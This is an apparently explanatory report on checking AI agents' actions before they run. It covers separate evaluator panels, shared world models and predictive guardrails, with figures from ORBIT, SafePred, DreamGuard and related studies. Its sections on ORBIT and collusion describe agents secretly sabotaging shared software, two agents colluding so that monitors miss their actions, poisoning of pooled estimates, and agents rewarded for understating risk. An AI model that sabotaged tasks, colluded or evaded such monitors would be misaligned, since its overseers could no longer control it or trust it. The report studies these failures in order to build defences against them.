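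The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) suggests multiplying a failure rate found in simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less realistic simulations. A factor of 3 would turn a 1% miss rate into 3%, but choosing the factor is a matter of judgement.

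They also recommend testing in stages, from simple simulations to a realistic sandbox, then a limited pilot, then full deployment with monitoring. Pilots often have extra human supervision, which can hide problems that appear once the supervisors leave.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

Suppose that on Monday an agent sets the cheap storage to delete files after 30 days, which is reasonable because that storage holds only temporary files. On Tuesday the agent moves the old backups there. An evaluator that reads only Tuesday's action would allow it, because moving backups is normally safe, and the backups would be deleted a month later.

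If the company tests only single actions, it might label both steps harmless and count the two approvals as successes. It therefore needs to test whole sequences, with labels for when an evaluator should step in. According to *StepSafe* (2026), existing labels identify an unsafe run or step, but not the step where the risk first becomes visible or the last step where someone could still prevent the harm. In this example, the risk becomes visible on Tuesday, so an alarm on Monday would be false, and the company has 30 days from Tuesday to prevent the loss.

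*SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a way to estimate risk over a whole task. The method tracks which data an agent has accessed, which abilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It treats each combination as a state in a Markov chain, where the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. It then calculates the chance that the agent will eventually cause a violation.

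For instance, suppose that at each step there is a 2% chance that the agent deletes the last copy of a backup, an 8% chance that the task ends safely and a 90% chance that the work continues as before. If h is the chance that the agent eventually deletes the last copy, then

h = 0.02 + 0.9h, so h = 0.02 / 0.1 = 20%

Checking only the next step would put the risk at 2%. But this method can only use what the state includes. If the state leaves out the 30-day setting, the calculation cannot connect Monday's action with Tuesday's.

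### ORBIT's comparison of monitors

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a framework for testing defences in multi-agent systems. In one experiment, agents running on GPT-5.4 fixed problems in shared software. In some runs, one agent secretly worked against the project, and in others, two did so together.

The researchers compared four defences. A monitor scored how suspicious each action was, from 0 to 1, without seeing what came before. A "guardian" did the same but also read the agent's history. Both blocked actions that scored above a threshold of 0.5. The other defences were security instructions in the agents' prompts and a separate model that summarised tool results before the agents read them. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

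| Defence | Attack success, one agent | Attack success, two agents | Problems solved, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Security instructions | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Summarising model | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

The monitor and guardian worked well against attacks by one agent, but no defence measurably reduced attacks by two agents. There were so few runs that the monitor could still have lowered or raised the success rate of those attacks by up to 14 points. Hagag and colleagues say the defences failed because each agent's actions can look harmless separately. The guardian's history did not help, perhaps because it covered only one agent at a time.

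The researchers also varied the threshold. The table shows attack success against one agent, and the number of false alarms across 50 harmless tasks.

| Threshold | Monitor: attack success | Monitor: false alarms | Guardian: attack success | Guardian: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 12% | 31 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 24% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 32% | 4 |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents usually found another way to continue, and the share of problems they solved did not change measurably. At a threshold of 0.9, the monitor still reduced attack success by 42 points, compared with 60 at the lowest threshold. These figures do not support Hagag and colleagues' claim that raising the threshold gives up most of the protection.

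The attacks followed fixed templates, so these defences would probably do worse against an attacker who adapts. In a separate scheduling test, colluding agents gained no measurable advantage even without a defence, so that test could not show whether any defence worked. A company should first confirm that the harm in its test cases happens when the evaluators are switched off.

### Failures that affect evaluators

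The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues comes from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. It describes six ways in which systems of several agents fail:

- Errors spread from one agent to the next.
- Agents misunderstand each other's messages.
- Agents built on similar models make the same mistakes, which the report calls monoculture collapse.
- Agents adopt each other's errors, which it calls conformity bias.
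- Agents make wrong assumptions about what others know or will do.
- Agents pursue goals that conflict.

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias matter most for evaluators, because both can lead them to agree on a wrong verdict. The institute's second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, calls this outcome false consensus. It also describes failures of testing and human oversight.

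| Failure | Effect on evaluators | Suggested controls |
|---|---|---|
| Monoculture collapse | They all miss the same harmful action | Use different models and prompts |
| Conformity bias | They repeat the first verdict they read | Hide other verdicts at first, vary the speaking order and shorten the shared history |
| Evaluator false consensus | A judge shares the acting agent's errors or favours its output | Use a different model for the judge and keep its scores out of the agent's training |
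| Agent-system evaluation gap | Each evaluator passes its own test, but the system fails | Test the full system and introduce faults |
| Oversight saturation | They escalate more cases than people can review | Limit each reviewer's load and plant known errors |

A company can test for conformity by showing an evaluator fake verdicts from the rest of the panel and counting how often it abandons a correct answer. To test how the system handles faults, the company could switch off the risk evaluator, or delay or corrupt a verdict, then check whether the system still blocks a dangerous deletion.

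The 2026 report also includes a case in which using different models did not prevent a shared error. In a mid-2025 experiment, agents from several companies were jointly organising an event. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real, and four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. For the backups, this would help an evaluator distinguish a real record that a copy is complete from a note that another agent wrote.

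### Logs and reviews after deployment

For every proposed action, the company should log:

- the proposal and the identity of the agent that made it
- what each evaluator read, and its verdict, score and reasons
- the versions of the models, prompts, thresholds and aggregation rule
- the final decision, including any human decision
- what happened afterwards, even if that becomes clear only years later

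Reviewing the alarms cannot reveal harmful actions that the evaluators missed, and reviewing a random sample of allowed actions is unlikely to. With the panel that catches 95% of harmful actions, about 1 in 19,000 allowed actions would be harmful, so a review of 1,000 would have a 5% chance of including at least one. The company should instead concentrate its reviews on irreversible actions and investigate every loss. It can also regularly send the evaluators proposals that are known to be harmful but cannot run, much as it would plant errors to test human reviewers.

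Reid and colleagues' 2025 report recommends rechecking a judge's verdicts against people's whenever the judge's model, the agents' models or the tasks change. The 2026 report adds a test of the logs, in which reviewers try to reconstruct past decisions from them and the company measures how accurately and quickly they do so.

Several signs suggest that an evaluator has stopped adding information:

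- On planted cases, it catches nothing that the others miss.
- Its verdict stays the same when someone changes a decisive fact, such as whether another copy exists.
- It agrees with the others when it can see their verdicts but not when it can't.
- After a model update, it starts making the same mistakes as another evaluator.

Agreement between evaluators on everyday actions means little, because almost all of those actions are harmless. A more useful test compares how often all the evaluators miss the same harmful case with how often they would if their errors were independent. In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

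An evaluator that has never flagged a problem may still be useful if it checks for a rare hazard. Before removing it, the company should test it on planted examples of that hazard.

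## How agents build and use a shared world model

So far, each evaluator has made its own estimates. One might put the chance that someone needs an old backup at 2%, and another at 5%. With a shared world model, agents combine what they know into one estimate, so a correction or a mistake affects all of them at once.

### The Gaia Network

Rafael Kaufmann and Roman Leventov set out one design in *Gaia Network* (2023). They compare it to the web, but with models of particular parts of the world instead of pages. A model might cover one farm or all farms. For the backups, the process would run as follows:

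1. The company builds a local model of its storage, with parameters such as the chance that someone will need a backup of a certain age. The model specifies which data it uses, such as the log of past requests.
2. The company links each parameter to a definition in a common catalogue, so that others know exactly what the figure measures.
3. The local model takes the network's current estimate as a starting point and updates it with the company's own data.
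4. The company publishes the updated estimate and its uncertainty, but keeps the request log private.
5. The network pools this estimate with those of other companies, and their models draw on the result.

A program called a decision engine then uses the network to evaluate actions. It queries the network for the likely outcomes of deleting, moving or keeping the backups, and applies the company's preferences and limits to those outcomes. The arithmetic can be the same as in the value and risk evaluators, but the probabilities come from the network.

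A shared world model can include several competing models of the same thing, so contributors do not have to agree. Each agent uses the model that predicts best for it. Agents can also trust contributors to different degrees, so two agents may get different pooled estimates.

The network gives contributors credit for improving other people's models. It measures the improvement as a reduction in variational free energy, which is a model's complexity minus its accuracy. Complexity is how far the model's beliefs have moved from their starting point, and accuracy is how well they fit the data. Kaufmann and Leventov want to use this measure to price knowledge, but they acknowledge that this needs more work.

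### Pooling two estimates

Suppose one company estimates a 2% chance that a backup is needed, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 1 percentage point. A second company has fewer records and estimates 5%, with a standard error of 2 points. A common method weights each estimate by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The weights are 1 and 0.25, so the pooled estimate is

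(1 × 2% + 0.25 × 5%) / (1 + 0.25) = 2.6%

and its standard error is 1 / √1.25, or about 0.9 points. The expected value of deletion falls from $2,000 to

6,000 − 0.026 × 200,000 = $800

for every agent that uses the estimate. The average of the worst 5% of cases falls from −$74,000 to −$98,000.

This calculation assumes that both companies face the same underlying chance, which is probably false if one is a hospital and the other an advertising agency. Partial pooling, which the Gaia prototype used, allows for such differences. If the true chance varies between companies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the other company's estimate has a variance of 2² + 2 × 2² = 12 as a guide to the first company's chance, so the first company should give it a weight of only 1/12. The first company's estimate then rises to 2.2% instead of 2.6%, and deletion is worth about $1,540.

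The method also assumes that the estimates rest on separate evidence. If the second company had copied the first one's 2%, pooling would cut the standard error from 1 point to 0.7 without any new evidence. The same double counting can happen by accident in step 3 above, because a company that starts from the pooled estimate publishes other companies' evidence along with its own. The network has to remove the other companies' evidence before it pools the estimates again.

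### Three related proposals

Other researchers have proposed shared models that differ in who builds them and in how they decide whether an action can go ahead.

| Proposal | Who builds the model | What it represents | Condition for allowing an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia Network | Anyone with a local model to contribute | Many linked models of cause and effect, which may disagree | The predicted outcomes meet the user's preferences and limits |
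| Open Agency Architecture and the original Safeguarded AI | AI systems and experts, with people reviewing the changes | The parts of the world that matter for the task, in mathematical form | A proof that the system's behaviour meets the safety specification |
| Scientist AI | A developer, by training a predictor on data | The probability that any given statement is true | Acting raises the odds of harm by less than a set amount |
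| Ecosystems of shared belief | Agents and people, by exchanging beliefs | The hidden causes of what each agent observes | None apart from the agent's own preferences |

#### Open Agency Architecture and Safeguarded AI

David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed the first of these in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Unlike Drexler's open agency model, it tests plans against a formal model of the world. AI "modellers" write the model from scientific data, and people review their changes much as programmers review code. Other AI services help people express their preferences in the model's terms. A planner then looks for a policy that satisfies those preferences, and a checker tests whether the policy is safe.

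When the evidence does not support a single probability, the model keeps a range, and the policy must be safe across all of it. If the chance that someone needs a backup could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, the checker has to consider 5%. At that level, deleting the backup has an expected value of −$4,000, so a rule against expected losses would forbid it, even though the expected value is $2,000 at the best guess of 2%.

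The idea became a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) described a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only with a proof of safety. AI systems would help experts write the world model and a safety specification, and people would audit both. Another AI would search for a proof that the system meets the specification. A simple, verified program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the same three parts (a world model, a specification and a verifier) to define a family of approaches.

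One sample specification requires the AI to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If the company applied that limit to the loss of a needed backup, the 2% risk from deletion would be 200 times too high. Moving the backups would also fail unless fewer than one copy in 200 was unreadable, since 2% × 1/200 is exactly 1 in 10,000. The agent would have to verify the copies before deleting the originals.

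The proof can show that the conclusion follows from the model's 2% figure, but not that the figure is right. Dalrymple once thought this objection was decisive against proofs about the real world, but now thinks good enough models are plausible.

#### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of world model, a predictor called Scientist AI that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. Scientist AI is a project of LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025.

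The training data distinguishes facts from claims. If a file in a backup contains the note "safe to delete", the data records only that someone wrote those words, and the predictor must estimate whether the claim is true. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. An agent rewarded for cutting storage costs might learn to understate the risk of deletion, but this predictor has no such incentive.

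To judge an action, a guardrail compares the chance of harm if the agent acts with the chance if it does not. It blocks the action if

logit(chance if it acts) − logit(chance if it does not) ≥ α

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and α is a limit that the designers set. Suppose the chance of losing a needed record is 2.6% if the agent deletes the backups and 0.1% if it keeps them. The difference is 3.3, which means that deletion multiplies the odds of a loss by about 27. With α at 0.5, the guardrail blocks it.

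The result depends heavily on how dangerous it is to do nothing. With the same limit, the guardrail would block an action that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, a log-odds difference of 0.69, but allow one that raised it from 50% to 60%, a difference of 0.41. Bengio and colleagues assume that holding back is the cautious choice, and write that cases where it carries its own risk need a separate analysis. They also acknowledge that many small increases, each within the limit, could add up to a large one. One remedy they leave to future work is a risk budget for the whole task.

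Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training accidentally produces a predictor with hidden goals. It states that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group predictors by how well they fit the training objective before training starts. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

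0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice, so the theorem does not yet give a usable number for any real system.

The theorem is also less relevant to the backups than to the chatbot, because a single wrong estimate could be enough to lose a backup. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their safety argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

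#### Ecosystems of shared belief

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead et al., 2022) builds on active inference, a theory of how living things perceive and act. In this theory, an agent has a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce what it observes. The agent chooses actions that it expects to reduce its uncertainty and bring about the outcomes it prefers.

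Friston and colleagues give the example of a person in a dark room who feels a tail, then legs, then a trunk, and eventually concludes that there is an elephant. Six people who tell each other what they feel reach that conclusion much faster, but only because they all know what a trunk is. Artificial agents would need the same common ground. Their messages would have to include probabilities, the variable these refer to and where they came from. Each agent would attend to the messages it expects to learn the most from.

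For the backups, one agent could read the catalogue, another could open the files and a third could check the legal department's open cases. If they all define "financial record" the same way, each can use what the others find.

This proposal has no separate approval step. Active inference gives the backup agent a reason to inspect a backup before deciding whether to delete it, because inspection would resolve its uncertainty about the contents. But if the agent's preferences give too little weight to a future loss, it could still delete the backup after inspecting it. The company would have to add a constraint or a risk limit to prevent this.

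### What exists so far

Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built Fangorn, a prototype of the Gaia Network, in the first half of 2023. Each node modelled one piece of land, using satellite data and reports from farming and conservation projects in Colombia. The node predicted the land's future condition, recommended actions where the model allowed it, and shared its parameters with other nodes. The developers used GPT-4 to help turn research and expert knowledge into model code.

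The prototype showed that people can connect local models and use them to make decisions about land. It did not check an AI agent's actions, and it lacked the free-energy economics and the models of which contributors to trust. It did not become a finished product because of a shortage of funds.

Dalrymple wrote in March 2024 that Safeguarded AI had largely replaced the Open Agency Architecture draft. In November 2025, ARIA stopped the part of the programme that was to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the abilities planned for the specialised AI.

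Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. Her new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and concludes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, where the thing to verify is often a piece of software, a much narrower target than the consequences of an agent's actions in the world.

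According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has also cancelled a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical processes. Existing projects of that kind continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The £59 million programme is due to end in late 2027.

Scientist AI is at an earlier stage. The 2026 paper sets requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm and leaves the experiments to future work. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources. LawZero will use them to train and evaluate the core components at scale. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In November 2026,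 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported that researchers were still building the system.

Friston and colleagues included a roadmap in the January 2024 version of their paper. It lists the theory of shared intelligence as "established", but both working software and large-scale deployment as "aspirational", with a timeframe of eight years. Software for single agents that use active inference already existed.

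### The cost of building the model

One commenter called the Open Agency Architecture far too ambitious and suggested starting with simulated worlds much simpler than ours. Dalrymple agreed with starting there, and expects AI to do much of the writing, which would leave people with a task more like code review. Dalrymple points out that Google's staff have reviewed every line of a codebase of billions of lines.

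The comparison with code is only partly reassuring, because a mistake in a program often shows up when someone runs it, while a cause missing from a world model may go unnoticed until the omission does harm. For example, a model of the backups that leaves out lawsuits could still pass every test on ordinary requests.

Kaufmann and Leventov doubt that any existing institution could organise one central model of the world. They would instead rely on people who already have a reason to build small models, such as farmers who want better forecasts. The company with the backups would need only a few figures, such as how often people request old files, how often copies fail and how much a loss costs. Using small models makes the project affordable, but rare events outside a local model remain a problem unless someone else on the network has modelled them.

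### The cold start

Another commenter asked what the Gaia Network would add to tools that developers can already build separately. One supporter of the proposal conceded in reply that a network with few models would offer little or no advantage, and suggested that developers build separate applications first and adopt a common protocol once exchanging information becomes valuable.

According to a second, more optimistic reply, the first users could start with estimates from published research, and each new user would then add evidence for the rest. People who had tried the prototype also reportedly kept asking for a finished version. That is a good sign for the tool, but it does not show that sharing estimates improved it. Comparing forecasts made with and without the pooled estimates would test this.

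The pooling example shows why the cold start is hard to overcome. Pooling reduces the standard error from 2 points to 0.9 for the company with poor records, but only from 1 point to 0.9 for the company with good records. Companies with better records therefore gain less from pooling, and the network would need its system of credit to attract them because they have the most to contribute. The prototype did not include that system.

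### Trust between contributors

A contributor can easily distort a pooled estimate if the network accepts reported uncertainties without checking them. Suppose a third company publishes a false estimate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.1 points. Its weight is 100, compared with 1.25 for the other two together, so the pooled estimate falls from 2.6% to 0.13%. Deletion now appears to be worth about $5,740, more than the $5,000 from cheap storage, and to fall within the risk limit, so every agent that relied on the network would delete its backups.

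Kaufmann and Leventov answer that agents would also model how trustworthy each contributor is. If agents cut the third company's weight to a hundredth, the estimate would be 1.5% and cheap storage would be the better choice again. The network also keeps every past contribution, so a false one cannot erase the true ones, and agents can later reduce its weight. Kaufmann and Leventov expect the network to get better at recognising bad contributions as it encounters more of them.

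This argument is reasonable for beliefs but weaker for irreversible actions. Agents that correct the estimate later still cannot restore the backups they have deleted. A company should therefore limit how much one new contribution can change an irreversible decision.

Privacy makes checking harder, because nobody else can inspect the request log behind the 0.1%. Ammann's open questions for Safeguarded AI include a similar problem: how one organisation can trust another's proof without seeing sensitive information. Zero-knowledge proofs might help, because they let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The company could use one to prove that it calculated 0.1% correctly from its log, but not that the log is genuine.

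Scientist AI treats false statements as claims that need an explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection against planted text, but acknowledge that it does not rule out attacks that systematically distort the training data or cause the software that separates claims from facts to mislabel them.

### Collusion

Agents that share a model could also cooperate against the people who rely on it. Suppose one agent reports how often people need backups, another proposes deletions, and both are rewarded for saving money. Both would benefit if the first agent's estimate were too low.

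Kaufmann and Leventov accept that collusion is possible. They believe the network could follow Drexler's principles for preventing it, but they leave the specific mechanisms to future research. They also say their own design adds a risk, because competition on the network would encourage developers to build agents with broad general abilities, which might be able to defeat the safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues' guarantee covers a single predictor. They leave open whether it still holds when several predictors interact.

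Dalrymple thinks that two highly capable AI systems with no constraints would probably collude, but that careful design and a large number of systems can make collusion very unlikely. The proof checker gives further protection, because an AI that searches for proofs can waste time or fail to find one but cannot make the checker accept a false proof. However, the checker does not protect the world model. If the AI modellers leave out the possibility of a lawsuit, the deletion could pass with a valid proof, and only a reviewer who noticed the omission could prevent it.

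## Choosing between separate evaluators and a shared world model

An error in a shared world model misleads every agent that relies on it. Separate evaluators reduce that danger, but they can approve an action for reasons that contradict each other. The better design for a task also depends on how late the harm appears, what a person needs to inspect and what resources the checks require.

### Contradictions between checks

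Suppose the value evaluator assumes that deleting the backups is permanent, so the company stops paying for storage and the deletion has an expected value of $2,000. The risk evaluator assumes that the provider keeps recoverable copies, so nothing can go wrong. The panel approves the deletion because both evaluators allow it, but their assumptions contradict each other, and the deletion is a bad choice under either one. If the provider keeps copies and charges for them, the company saves nothing. If it does not keep copies, the worst 5% of cases average a loss of $74,000, which exceeds the company's $50,000 limit.

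The best reason to share a world model is that every check would then use the same answer about whether copies remain.

Contradictions between agents can also expose mistakes. *ExComm* (2026) examined agents that worked on the same problem in parallel. Between 67.0% and 71.5% of their errors conflicted with what another agent believed at the same step, so comparing beliefs could reveal most errors. Replacing the conflicting beliefs with one agreed answer is risky, because if that answer is wrong, the agents will no longer disagree and later comparisons will miss the error. *ExComm* therefore uses a softer update and prevents agents from reading each other's beliefs.

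Contradictions help only if someone acts on them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They conclude that independent judges reading this evidence could have caught most of the failures. That supports using separate evaluators with their own access to the evidence, but it is an estimate, because nobody reran the tasks with such judges. The estimate also relies on labels produced by a language model, Claude.

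### How far one mistake spreads

Suppose the true chance that someone needs a backup is 5%, but the shared model estimates it at 0.4%. The value evaluator calculates an expected gain of $5,200, and the risk evaluator calculates an average loss of $10,000 in the worst 5% of cases, so both approve the deletion. With the true figure, the expected value is −$4,000 and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is $194,000.

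If each evaluator made its own estimate, both would have to be wrong to approve this deletion. But if their errors were as strongly correlated as those in Ji's panel, separate estimates would help much less than they seem to.

Separate agents can also pass a mistake to each other. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how one false statement can become a stable "false consensus" when agents keep reusing it as context. A shared model is easier to repair in such cases because one correction applies to every check.

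A world model's errors also do more damage when an agent searches for the best action. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), the search can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If the model underestimates the value of old contracts, for example, the backup agent will tend to propose deleting the backups that contain them.

### Harm that appears later

A world model's advantage is clearest when harm builds up over several steps. In the earlier example, an agent moved the old backups to cheap storage that it had set to delete files after 30 days. A world model that includes this setting would predict the loss. An evaluator with the full history could also predict it, but would have to notice the setting among many other steps.

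Wang and colleagues found that errors typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, with a median gap of another 67% of the run before the visible failure. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. Predicting harm is valuable because undoing it afterwards often does not work. But forecasts tend to get less accurate further ahead, because each predicted step builds on errors in the previous ones.

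### What a person can inspect

A manager can see which check objected and the reason it gave when the evaluators are separate, and may also see the assumption behind the decision when they share a world model. *Gaia Network* mostly assumes models whose parameters have meaningful names, so the manager could find the 0.4%, replace it with 5% and see whether the verdict changes. This would not work if the world model were a neural network whose internal numbers have no clear meaning.

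*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing agents' beliefs in an explicit structure that people can trace. A "Cognitive Firewall" would limit or reject weakly supported updates that show signs of manipulation. For the backups, it might block an update that lowered the estimated chance of a loss just because an unsigned note called the files worthless.

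### Cost

Separate evaluators repeat some of the same work on every action. A shared world model costs more to build and maintain but might make each check cheaper. If it cost $20,000 to build and saved 15 cents per action, it would pay for itself after about 133,000 actions. That could make sense for a large cloud provider, but not for a company that only deletes old backups once a month.

The saving is not guaranteed, because a language model that forecasts the consequences of every action can cost more than several simple evaluators.

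### SafePred

No published experiment appears to directly compare separate evaluators with a world model that many agents build together. The closest systems tested so far are predictive guardrails, which forecast an action's consequences before deciding whether to allow it. They use a single predictor, so experiments on them can show whether forecasting helps but not whether agents can combine their knowledge.

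Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, built one for agents that operate a computer. A language model serves as the world model. It receives the current screen in text form, the proposed action, the task, the safety policies, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It then makes two forecasts:

- The short-term forecast describes what will change on the screen. For the deletion, the files would disappear and the storage total would fall.
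- The long-term forecast describes how the action will affect the rest of the task, including anything nobody can undo. Here, nobody could recover the files if an auditor asked for them.

The long-term forecast is a general description, because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulation unreliable. The model then lists the policies that the predicted results would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. The action runs unless the score is too high, in which case the agent receives an explanation and a suggestion for a safer action, and revises its plan.

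The tests used an agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model. OS-Harm covers desktop tasks, and WASP covers web tasks with malicious instructions planted in the pages. HarmonyGuard, a competing method, evaluates actions from the current state without forecasting.

| Guard | OS-Harm: policy followed | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: policy followed | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
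| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, probably because it guides the agent as well as blocking actions. But most of the improvement came from preventing short-term risks, which include all the attacks in WASP. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risks, and the unguarded agent broke policy in three of them. SafePred prevented all three violations, which is encouraging but very little evidence that it works for long-term risks.

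The paper also gives a completion rate of 35.0% for the 44 tasks, but this appears to be the rate for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. Its other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44, compared with 10 without a guard.

SafePred used 86% more tokens per task than the unguarded agent and took about three times as long. Chen and colleagues see predictive guardrails as a complement to ordinary checks.

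### DreamGuard

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by removing written forecasts. It summarises the run so far in a fixed-size set of numbers. When the agent proposes an action, a small neural network predicts how that summary would change and produces two scores, which estimate whether the action would cause harm immediately and whether the run is heading towards harm.

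DreamGuard tracks the second score in two ways, as a running average over the whole run and as an average over recent steps. It combines both with the immediate score in what statisticians call a noisy-or:

S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃)

where each p is a score and each w is its weight. With weights of 1, three scores of 0.3 combine to 0.66, whereas their average would be 0.3. Several weak warnings can therefore stop an action together. The system blocks the action if the immediate score is too high, and holds it if the combined score is. Lin and colleagues set these limits using safe runs, so that only a chosen share of them would trigger a false alarm.

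The network takes about 25 milliseconds per check. In the same tests, SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds. The table compares their results.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: safe runs stopped | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
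| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, but that result probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere, because it was trained on other runs from that benchmark and took its limits from them. On AgentDojo, it stopped safe runs at eight times the rate it did on SafetyDrift. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating it with data from the setting where a company will use it.

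In live runs with an agent on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard had the highest safety rate of the guards tested, 72.9%, with a utility rate of 90.4%. Many runs were still unsafe. DreamGuard also returns scores without a written explanation or a safer alternative, so a manager would learn that deleting the backups is risky but not why.

### Other predictive guardrails

Some systems train the forecaster and the judge together. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, train one model to do both jobs. The model earns a reward when its forecast matches what happened next and when the forecast helps it to judge safety correctly. Averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

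| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No guard | 43.2% |
| Full system | 7.2% |
| No training in forecasting | 14.9% |
| Forecasting and judging trained separately | 25.4% |
| Given the true future instead of a forecast | 5.2% |

Forecasting clearly helped in these tests. Using the forecast also worked almost as well as using the true future, which is promising, but the guard had access to most of the run by the time it had to decide. When it had access to only the first quarter of each run, 28.0% of attacks succeeded, so forecasts are weakest early in a run, when a warning would be most useful.

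*SafeMCP* (2026) intervenes before the agent chooses an action. It predicts which tools could become dangerous and removes them from the agent's options. For example, it might remove the backup agent's command for deleting files but leave the one for copying them. It also has a separate fail-safe for immediate threats.

### When forecasts do not improve safety

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether forecasts actually cause the improvements. They compared three settings:

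- **No prediction:** the agent acts without a world model.
- **Informed:** the agent can consult a world model but may ignore it.
- **Constrained:** the world model checks each eligible action, and the agent must revise any action that the guard blocks.

The tests used simulated household tasks and digital workflows. The workflows came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) with 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance and healthcare. Its safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent misuses tools, opens the wrong resources or shares information it should not.

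Here are the results for GPT-5.6-Terra. The first two columns are scores, and the last two are percentages of tasks.

| Setting | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: completed safely | Household: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5% | 97.5% |
| Informed | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0% | 95.0% |
| Constrained | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0% | 94.0% |

On the digital tasks, the constrained setting raised the safety score for all four models tested, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, but task completion fell for three of them. Averaged across models, the constrained setting used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction. On the household tasks, the share completed safely rose for only one model, Gemini-3.7-Flash, and fell slightly or substantially for the other three.

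Some of these differences may be due to chance. In the informed household setting, GPT-5.6-Terra completed 5.5 percentage points fewer tasks safely with access to the world model than without it, but it never consulted the world model, so forecasts cannot explain the difference.

#### Forecasts of later risks

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately, using recorded runs. Several models found a much smaller share of the risky actions when they had to look beyond the current action, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly high.

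Accuracy can hide this problem because most actions are safe. Suppose 5 of 100 future actions are risky, and a model finds one of them and raises no false alarms. It is right about 96 of the 100 actions but misses 80% of the risky ones. A company should therefore choose a forecaster by the share of risky actions it finds and how often it raises false alarms.

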